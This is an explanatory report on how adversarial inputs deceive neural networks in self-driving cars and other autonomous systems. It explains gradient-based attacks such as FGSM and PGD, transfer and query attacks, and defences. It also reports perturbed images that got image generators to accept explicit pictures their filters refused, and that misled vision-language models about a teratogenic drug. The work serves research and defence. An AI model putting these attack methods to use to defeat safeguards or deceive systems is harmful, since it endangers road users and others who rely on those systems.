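# How Deceptive Inputs to Neural Networks Affect the Predictability and Reliability of Autonomous Systems

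## Reliability, predictability and how autonomous systems see

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person ordering each action. Examples include self-driving cars, many drones, some mobile robots and the air-defence weapons that fire on incoming missiles. Older systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Newer ones do part of the work, especially interpreting camera images, with neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Researchers have studied a weakness in these networks for more than a decade. Someone who controls part of what the sensors record, for example by putting stickers on a road sign or aiming a laser at a detector, can make the network err, sometimes in ways that no human would.

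The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect people in armed conflict, took an interest in this weakness because of its concern with autonomous weapons. In June 2018 it gathered experts in robotics and artificial intelligence to learn about human control from experience with civilian machines. The resulting report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), holds that the vulnerability of learned systems to tricking or spoofing "amplifies the core problems of predictability and reliability". Spoofing means making a sensor or a network register something that is not there, or miss something that is. The following sections test the ICRC's claim on concrete cases, most of them civilian. The claim depends on the terms "predictability" and "reliability", which are near synonyms in everyday speech.

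### Reliability and predictability

The ICRC uses "reliability" to mean how consistently a system functions as intended, without malfunctions or unintended effects. In practice, it is a measure of how often the system fails. Predictability is knowledge of how the system will function in any circumstances of use, including its effects. In the narrow sense, this means knowing the process by which the system carries out its task; in the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome of switching it on at a particular place and time.

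The ICRC illustrates the difference with the anti-personnel landmine. A well-made mine is highly reliable because it always detonates under a certain weight. It is also highly predictable in the narrow sense that anyone can state what triggers it. But the person who lays the mine does not know who or what will step on it, or when, and so cannot foresee the consequences. This unpredictability led to indiscriminate harm to civilians in most places where armies used such mines, and in 1997 to the convention that bans them. Conversely, a machine may be predictable in its general functioning and likely effects but still break down often.

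The ICRC argues that a machine's reliability and predictability depend not only on its design but also on its environment, how it interacts with that environment and the complexity of its task. A robot that behaves predictably in one setting may therefore stop doing so when the setting changes, and a deceiver changes the setting on purpose. If the ICRC's claim is right, deception should amplify problems with both properties. Amplified reliability problems would appear as failures much more frequent than ordinary testing had measured, and amplified predictability problems as failures whose form or timing neither the maker nor the user could have foreseen.

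### From sensor to steering

Roboticists describe an autonomous system as a closed loop of sensing, "thinking" and acting, in which each action changes what the sensors record next. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, describes the three software modules that the loop runs through in these cars. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene, including the positions of cyclists, lorries and lane boundaries. Planning works out where the car is, predicts how the things around it will move and chooses a path. Control converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking commands.

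Perception usually draws on several sensors with different weaknesses. Cameras are cheap and record fine detail, including the text and colour of signs, but perform poorly in low light. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed and keeps working in fog and rain, but its resolution is low. Sensor fusion combines these into one estimate of the surroundings. Some designs merge the data before interpreting it. Others detect objects separately for each sensor and then match the results, for instance by treating a LiDAR detection and a camera detection as one object when they overlap by more than a set amount. Fusion is meant to let one sensor make up for another's weaknesses, but Khan and colleagues point out that an attacker can target the matching procedure itself.

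Each module treats the output of the one before it as correct. The planning software's only information about the road is the description that perception supplies, and the control software does not evaluate the plan it carries out. A false description can therefore lead the car to hit something even when the planning and control software work perfectly.

### What the network takes in and gives out

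To a computer, a picture is an array of numbers. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million of them, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. A neural network classifier takes the array, x, and computes a score for each of K fixed categories, f₁(x) to f_K(x). Its answer is the category with the highest score. A small alteration to the image can therefore change the answer completely if it raises a wrong category's score just above the right one's.

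A classifier labels an image as a whole. An autonomous car must also locate objects, so it uses an object detector. For each object it detects, the detector returns a box around a region of the image, a label for what the box contains, and a confidence score. It returns nothing for a region where it detects no object, so an attacker can try to cause either a wrong label or a missing box.

A network's confidence score is easy to misread. The ICRC asks what it would mean for reliability if a car's software identified an object as "89% stop sign", and whether the figure ought to be 99.9%. The network calculates this score itself, and the score does not measure how often the car has identified stop signs correctly. A network can also give a wrong answer a high score.

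The network learns the rule that connects the numbers to the label, rather than having an engineer write it. During training, developers give the network a large set of labelled examples, and a procedure adjusts its internal values step by step to reduce a measure of its error on them. In a typical air-defence system, by contrast, the program fires when an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain trajectory, and anyone with access to the code can read that condition. The developers of a trained network know how they trained it and how it scored on test images, but not what it learned. The ICRC gives the example of a classifier whose training pictures all showed cats on chairs. It may recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or label a picture of a chair as a cat. Narrow predictability, which even a landmine has, is therefore already weak in a trained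 network before anyone tries to deceive it.

### A natural error, second by second

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how an error at one stage of an autonomous system affects later stages. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 44 miles per hour struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and found that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software's subsequent interpretation of her appears below.

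| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
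| 1.5 | Other | Static; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The unstable labels mattered because the planning software ignored an object's earlier positions in forecasting its path whenever the label changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The system was also not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By then, braking within its permitted limits could not prevent the collision, and the software only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

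Uber's arrangement was human-on-the-loop, meaning that a person supervised the system and could intervene. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The same perception error might therefore have ended in a hard stop, a near miss or a death, depending on whether the operator was attentive and whether the emergency braking was active.

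### Deception by object and deception by signal

The failure of the car in Tempe was a natural error, one that arises from design flaws or inaccuracy rather than deception. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes such errors and classifies only deliberate attacks. Some attacks tamper with a network's training data, but the ones that matter most for vehicles already on the road are evasion attacks, which manipulate the inputs to a trained network. NIST uses "adversarial example" for a modified sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. The wider term "adversarial input" also covers physical scenes arranged to have that effect. An attack is targeted when the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance (a stop sign must be classified as a speed limit sign) and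 untargeted when any wrong answer will do.

With a typical adversarial input, the sensor works properly and the error arises in the network, from something it learned. A camera pointed at a stop sign with stickers on it, for example, records both accurately. Other attacks feed the sensor itself a false signal. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites makes a GPS receiver compute the wrong position, and a well-timed laser adds points to a LiDAR's point cloud where there is no object. Training the network better on road scenes does not correct a false GPS position. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on self-driving cars, separates changes to the physical world, which made up 63% of the attack methods it counted, from attacks on sensors, which made up 28%. The two categories overlap in practice, because some attackers place false laser points exactly where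 a network is likely to mistake them for a vehicle.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its structure and internal values, and can calculate which changes to the input will do the most harm. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption, but researchers make it to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and observe the answers, but recent techniques usually need fewer than 1,000 such queries to fool an image classifier. Some attackers need no queries, because an input designed against one network tends to mislead others, which is known as transfer. They train a substitute network, attack it with full knowledge, and try the result on the real target, so keeping a car's software secret is weak protection.

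Real attackers may use simpler methods. NIST's taxonomy describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages whose operators had set aside 4,600 uncertain cases. Researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

Researchers usually express an attack's strength as its success rate, the share of attempts in which the system errs as the attacker intended. That rate depends on what counts as the system. Shen and colleagues distinguish component-level evaluation, which tests only the output of the attacked network, from system-level evaluation, which tests how the whole vehicle drives with all its software running and its movements affecting what it senses next. Only about a quarter of the work they surveyed included any system-level test. For camera-based object detection, the component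 researchers had studied most, the share was 7.4%.

An error in one component may not affect how the vehicle drives. The detector may miss an object that is still too far away to matter for braking, or miss it in a few frames while the tracking software carries it forward from earlier ones. When Shen and colleagues simulated attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks, designed to make objects vanish from a detector's output, on a complete driving system. None caused a collision or a traffic violation. The attacks became significantly more effective once the researchers redesigned them to account for the rest of the car, so the earlier failures reflect the design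 of the attacks more than the safety of the cars.

The opposite discrepancy also occurs. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search, again in simulation, for perception errors that make the planning software fail. Many of the errors it found looked harmless by the usual measures of perception quality. Neither a low error score for the network nor a high attack success rate against it is therefore enough to establish whether the car is safe. Why some errors spread through the system and others fade remains poorly understood, and *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) identified a lack of research on the question.

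## Small image changes that flip a neural network's answer

Research on deceiving cars and robots grew out of a laboratory finding about image classifiers tested on their own. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a particular wrong label, while keeping every pixel value within its normal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an optimisation procedure that weighs the size of the change against the network's error. It succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", although the average change was less than two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

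Random noise has a much smaller effect. One of the team's small networks for reading handwritten digits misread 2% of the digits in a test set, and 2.2% after the researchers added random noise. When they instead made changes of about the same size designed to fool this network, it misread every digit. With random noise about sixteen times stronger, the digits were barely legible, but the network still read 51% of them correctly. An ordinary test would therefore have put this network's failure rate at 2%, but someone who chose the inputs could have raised it to 100%. This is a simple example of the ICRC's claim about reliability, although the attacker here needed full knowledge of the network.

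Images altered to mislead one network also misled others, though less often. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Images designed against the first network misled the second 5.9% of the time. When the researchers made the same changes more than 50% stronger, the images misled the second network 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. Because the two networks shared no training images, the weakness could not be an accident of one network's training set.

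### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs lie in rare "pockets" scattered so finely among normal images that there is one near almost every picture, much as there is a fraction near every number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed something simpler, which starts from the plainest possible classifier. It multiplies each of the image's n values by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

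s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. This limit is the perturbation budget. Changing the value xᵢ by ηᵢ moves the score by wᵢηᵢ, which can never exceed ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative, that is, by setting ηᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). Every value then pushes the score the same way, and the total movement is

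ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. About half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and the typical size of the change (the standard deviation) is ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

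A common input size for image classifiers is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 150,528. If all the weights have the same size m, the chosen change moves the score by εmn and the random change typically moves it by εm√n, a ratio of √n, or about 388. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.001, for example, the chosen change moves the score by 1.5 and the random one by 0.004. Random changes would need an ε of almost 4 to have the same effect, but pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Equal weights are the most favourable case for the attacker. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 310. In both cases the ratio grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any single pixel stays the same.

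A deep network is not a weighted sum, but over a short enough distance it behaves roughly like one. Let L be the measure of error that training reduces. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇L, lists how quickly the error rises as each input value rises. For a small change η, the error becomes approximately L + η·∇L, so the gradient takes the place of the weights and the same reasoning gives the most damaging change:

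x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. Training adjusts the network's internal values to lower the error, while the attacker adjusts the image to raise it. This takes a single step instead of the long search used in 2013. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker calculates L for that label and subtracts the step.

When the method could change each pixel value by up to 0.25, it made one network misread 89.4% of images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On small colour photographs, with a limit of 0.1, the error rate was 87%. The best-known result is a photograph of a panda that a network called GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after changes of 0.007 per value, which are too small to notice. The high confidence scores matter for autonomous systems because a machine designed to slow down or hand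 over control when its network reports low confidence might not do so when the network is deceived.

### Repeated steps, queries and substitutes

The one-step method relies on a straight-line approximation that soon becomes inaccurate as the change to the image grows. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports error rates of 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for limits on the brightness change ranging from 2 to 32 steps. Raising the limit sixteenfold helped the attacker very little, as one would expect if the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

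Iterated attacks solve this by taking many small steps. After each step, the attacker recalculates the gradient at the new image, takes another step, and trims back any value that is more than ε from the original. This is usually called projected gradient descent. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), lists early refinements, including a version that keeps momentum from earlier steps and one that begins with a random change. The number of steps has since grown from one to hundreds or thousands. An attack that fails with few steps may succeed with more, so a low success rate in a test may reflect the number of steps as much as the network's robustness.

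All of these methods need the gradient, which only someone with the network's internal values can calculate exactly. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, divide the alternatives into attacks that query the target and attacks that transfer to it. If the target returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still follow the boundary at which the label changes, though this usually takes more queries. A transfer attack is harder to notice in advance because the attacker prepares it on substitute networks, so the target's operator has no series of suspicious queries to detect.

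### Rival explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues offered evidence that near-linearity is the main cause. Their attack method assumes near-linearity, and it succeeds. When they moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the wrong labels filled broad, continuous stretches rather than the isolated points predicted by the theory of scattered pockets. They also tested a highly nonlinear type of network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misread 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Such networks perform poorly when images vary in ordinary ways, and deep versions designed to resist attack trained poorly.

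Near-linearity would also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a change that misleads one should mislead the others in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a deep network and a simple linear one gave the same answer on 84.6% of the adversarial images that both got wrong. For the deep network and the strongly non-linear one, the figure was 54.3%.

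The linear explanation does not hold in its strict form. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network's output stops being linear as an image changes. It found that an ordinary image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces, with significantly more bends between them than in a random direction. The network is therefore less linear in the adversarial direction, where the explanation requires it to be close to linear. Many small changes to an image can still add up to a large change in the output, and one step along the gradient still causes errors, but linearity cannot be the whole reason.

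A second group of explanations is based on the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions. An image of 150,528 values is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of such spaces a network assigns to each category. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network confidently classified it as, for example, a cat, repeated this many times, and counted the independent directions in which the resulting images varied. Natural photographs of a category vary in about 20 directions. For CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text, the images that strongly matched a given description varied in about 135,000 directions, and those that matched a string of meaningless letters varied in just as many. Almost all of these images look like noise to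 a person. Regions this large lie close to every point in the space, so any photograph is a short distance from an image that the network would confidently classify as a cat.

The theory predicts that networks with smaller regions should be harder to mislead. Salvatore and colleagues checked 18 networks of varying resistance and found that those with smaller regions tended to be more resistant. Even the most resistant ones, trained on small photographs, had regions of about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for the photographs themselves. The evidence that smaller regions cause this resistance is weaker because it rests on a simplified model in which the regions are ellipsoids. Something else about training could both shrink the regions and make the network resistant.

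*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the data. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that people cannot perceive. With labels y of +1 or −1, the paper calls a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. According to the paper, adversarial inputs work by reversing features that are useful but not robustly useful.

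In the main experiment, the researchers took ordinary training photographs in ten categories and altered each one slightly, so that a standard network put it in a different category. They then relabelled each photograph with that wrong category. To a person, the photographs just looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. The researchers trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. In a harder version, all the photographs in a category were given the same wrong label, so that learning from the visible content would mislead the network. It still got 43.7% right. The slight alterations must have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

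In a companion experiment, the team filtered the training images to keep mainly the features an attack-resistant network responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that also had considerable resistance. The theory also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled collection were also misled most often by the original adversarial images.

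This is the strongest experimental case of the three, though Ilyas and colleagues did not present it as complete. They acknowledged that another researcher had built adversarial inputs that use no such features, do not transfer to other networks, and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of internal values. Critics have also questioned what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the fragile features were as useful as natural ones, they should be enough for learning good general representations of images, and disputes that they are enough.

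*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another possible explanation. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can change one feature by slightly changing many unrelated features that share its neurons. The paper also notes that no explanation is widely accepted. Several of the proposed explanations are compatible, and more than one mechanism probably contributes.

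The dispute matters for predictability in the narrow sense. If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, an accurate classifier depends on patterns its developers cannot see, and ordinary training for accuracy favors those patterns. Developers can then predict with some confidence that adversarial inputs exist and that many made for other networks will also fool theirs, but they cannot predict which altered images will cause which errors until someone computes those images.

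### Current models

Most of this work concerned classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Many newer systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Developers increasingly use these models to plan robots' actions. They are far larger than the networks of 2013 and have learned from far more data, which might make the old methods fail on them. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested this with existing algorithms in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). The title refers to the danger that people will trust a model's confident answer without realising that it is about a different image from the one they see.

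CLIP models convert an image into a list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar lists. Zhang and colleagues altered each picture so that several public CLIP models produced nearly the same numbers for it as for an unrelated image or phrase. They used standard projected gradient descent with 15,000 steps and, for most pictures, limited the change to 8/255. They then tested the altered pictures on commercial and openly released models whose internal values they had not used, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and versions of Gemini 3.

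In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Apollo 11 moon landing, to match the phrase "fake news", and asked each model five times whether each picture was authentic. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the event fake every time, GPT-5.4 did so in 67.5% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. In a second test, with 90 altered portraits of celebrities, four models failed to name the person shown in 84 to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22 to 54%. As with the older classifiers, causing some error is much easier than causing a specific one. In a third test, image generators that had refused to process explicit pictures accepted altered versions of them in 70 to 100% of attempts.

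The paper's headline range of 22 to 100% comes from the portraits and the tests of content filters, and it does not apply equally to every model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people, so the team left them out of the portrait test, and the evidence on Claude is mostly a handful of pictures. In one serious case among them, the researchers altered a photograph of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that it resembled a prenatal supplement. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, said in all five attempts that it was safe to take in pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave a warning.

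The attack has limits. Halving the budget to 4/255 reduced targeted success on the portraits almost to zero. Images with prominent writing were harder to disguise because the models read the text, and the drug packet needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. Even at 8/255, an attentive person could sometimes notice the changes. Zhang and colleagues also picked suitable pairs of images by hand, but a real attacker could do the same, test many variants privately and use only the ones that work. They therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

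Nie and colleagues later tested 24 newer models with a stronger attack. It matches a target at several layers of the substitute networks, while earlier methods used only the last layer. At a budget of 16/255, it succeeded against ten leading commercial models 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% for an older method using the same substitutes. Much of the danger to a fixed model may therefore come from attacks invented after it goes on sale. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

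In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to supply a good starting point for iterated attacks. Against six open models, 50 steps from that point worked slightly better than 300 steps from a random one. In November 2026 they reported tests on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The table compares the results of these tests with the earlier ones.

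| Test | Budget | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, eight historical photographs | 8/255 | 67.5% (5.4) | 37.5% (Opus 4.6) | 100% (3 Pro Image Preview) |
| Nie and colleagues | 8/255 | 52% (5.4) | 40% (4.6) | 53% (3.1) |
| Nie and colleagues | 16/255 | 77.2% (5.4) | 81.6% (4.6) | 80.9% (3.1) |
| Shahgir and colleagues | 16/255 | 36.8% (6.1 Sol) | 72.1% (Opus 5.5) | 50.7% (4 Argon) |

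No model in the table was immune, and success rates depended heavily on the budget. In a separate test on six open models, Shahgir and colleagues reached only 25.4% at 8/255. The lower figures in the last row do not show that the newer models are safer, because the attacks and images differed. The two later teams also counted a success when another language model judged the descriptions of the target and the altered image to be at least roughly half alike, which is a looser standard than naming a chosen person.

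Altered images can also mislead models through their ordinary browser pages, as well as through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples that misled GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the browser. In one, all three models described a picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. These examples were selected, so they do not provide a failure rate.

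In all of these tests, the attacker set the pixel values of the image file directly. Someone who wants to deceive a car usually cannot do that, because the car's own camera produces the image. A pattern printed on an object has to survive changes in distance, angle and light as the car moves to have any effect.

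## Attempts to make neural networks resist such inputs

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on correctly labelled images that have been altered to make it err. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in 2014 together with their one-step attack. However, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that when the permitted alterations were large, a network trained on one-step attacks learned only the narrow range of alterations those attacks produce. It had no resistance to iterated attacks and also performed poorly on ordinary images.

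### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the internal values θ that make the average error L(θ, x, y) as small as possible over the training images x and their labels y. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's error with the largest error an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

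This is a min-max problem. The attacker picks the change δ that raises the error most, and the developer picks the θ that minimizes this worst-case error. If the developer could bring it close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the network on those images.

Nobody can solve either half of this problem exactly for a large network, so the training program alternates between them. It takes a small batch of images and runs projected gradient descent on each one (seven steps in the main experiment on photographs) to find a damaging change within the allowed limit. It then adjusts the network's internal values slightly to lower the error on the altered images, and computes the next batch of attacks against the adjusted network.

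The method works only if those few steps find something close to the worst permitted change. To check this, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The attacks produced many different altered images, but the network's error was nearly the same size on all versions of a given image, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no other attack based on gradients would do much better, though they could not exclude rare, far more damaging changes that the search had missed.

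On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, a network trained with the method classified 45.8% of the photographs correctly under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. On handwritten digits, where the limit was 0.3 of the range, the network classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack tested. Accuracy on the digits dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded the limit used in training.

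Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training step that includes a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. Developers can reduce this by using fewer attack steps. The four main networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, trained against three-step attacks. Adversarial training also requires a larger network than ordinary training does. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every image the same label.

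Defended networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Mądry's network got 87.3% of unaltered photographs right, compared with 95.2% for the same design after normal training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 networks listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. The 30 networks trained on ImageNet were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than normally trained networks of the same design. Their average accuracy was 73.1%, so they made nearly 50% more mistakes than the normally trained networks.

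Whether this defense is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks occur. The 30 defended networks classified 46.7% of attacked images correctly on average. If an undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, the defended network makes fewer mistakes overall only when an attacker has altered more than about 15% of the images it sees. Few cars will be attacked that often. However, this calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, and an attacker would choose the moment when a mistake does the most harm.

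### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation than adversarial training, and for a while they seemed to have found them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had evidence of resisting white-box attacks, but seven depended on what they called obfuscated gradients.

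A defence can make the gradient useless to iterative attacks without removing any adversarial inputs. If the system first rounds the pixel values, for instance, its output changes in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Other defences add random changes to each image, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next, or pass the image through so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows extremely large. The attack then fails because it can no longer use the gradient to find misleading images, even though these are still as close to the original images as before.

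Athalye and colleagues recovered usable gradients by replacing discontinuous steps with smooth approximations and, where a defence used randomness, averaging over many random draws. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 9% for six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, and to 55% for the seventh. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's kept 47% accuracy, in line with the original result, and a variant kept 15% against attacks limited to smaller changes to the input.

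The study also gave evaluators a list of checks for their results. An iterated attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it. Success should rise as the attacker is allowed to change the picture more, and reach 100% when there is no limit, because the attacker can then replace the picture altogether. If a result fails one of these checks, the attack is probably faulty and the defence's score too high.

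Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. Almost no published defences had been tested this way in 2017, but nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then chose thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences and broke them all with existing techniques, leaving most no more robust than a baseline network. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out what would beat their own.

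One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's answers change abruptly and the gradient is of little use to an attacker. RobustBench records that the method's measured accuracy fell as the attacks improved. One version was 18.5% accurate under the leaderboard's standard attacks, but only 7.4% accurate when two of those attacks were repeated, one of them many times. Another version was 0.16% accurate under the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the method.

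Tramèr and colleagues recommended attacking the whole defence, including any image processing before classification, and keeping the attack as simple as possible. They also warned that, although many papers had reported improvements from adding a new defence to adversarial training, several of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone.

For buyers of autonomous systems, this history is relevant to predictability as well as reliability. The published accuracy of these defences under attack measured how well they resisted attacks their designers had thought of. It gave little indication of how they would perform after someone studied the defence and developed a better attack.

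### GARD and automated testing

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military research, set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in response to this problem. In announcing it, DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. According to DARPA's programme summary, *GARD*, the aim was to develop a theory of why learned systems are vulnerable, build defences against broad categories of attack, and test those defences in realistic scenarios.

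GARD's public products are mostly testing aids. They include Armory, a platform for running defences against known attacks in scenarios that researchers can modify, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that the programme developed further. DARPA (2021) promoted both as ways to get repeatable results. The others are APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches mislead object detectors, and a collection of practice defences from Google for training evaluators.

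DARPA also passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office as the programme wound down in 2024. Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, illustrated the danger with a sticker that makes a network mistake a tank for a school bus. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes him as saying that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both stickers and noise patterns. The phrase compares them with other defences, most of which were poor. GARD clearly improved ways of measuring how vulnerable networks are to such inputs, but there is much less public evidence that it built the general defence it aimed for.

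Testing remained slow because it needed experts. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs its own attack. AI agents have since begun to do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could break published image defences. Together, the agents broke 37% of 51 real implementations and 87% of 24 practice defences that use the same ideas in tidier code. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

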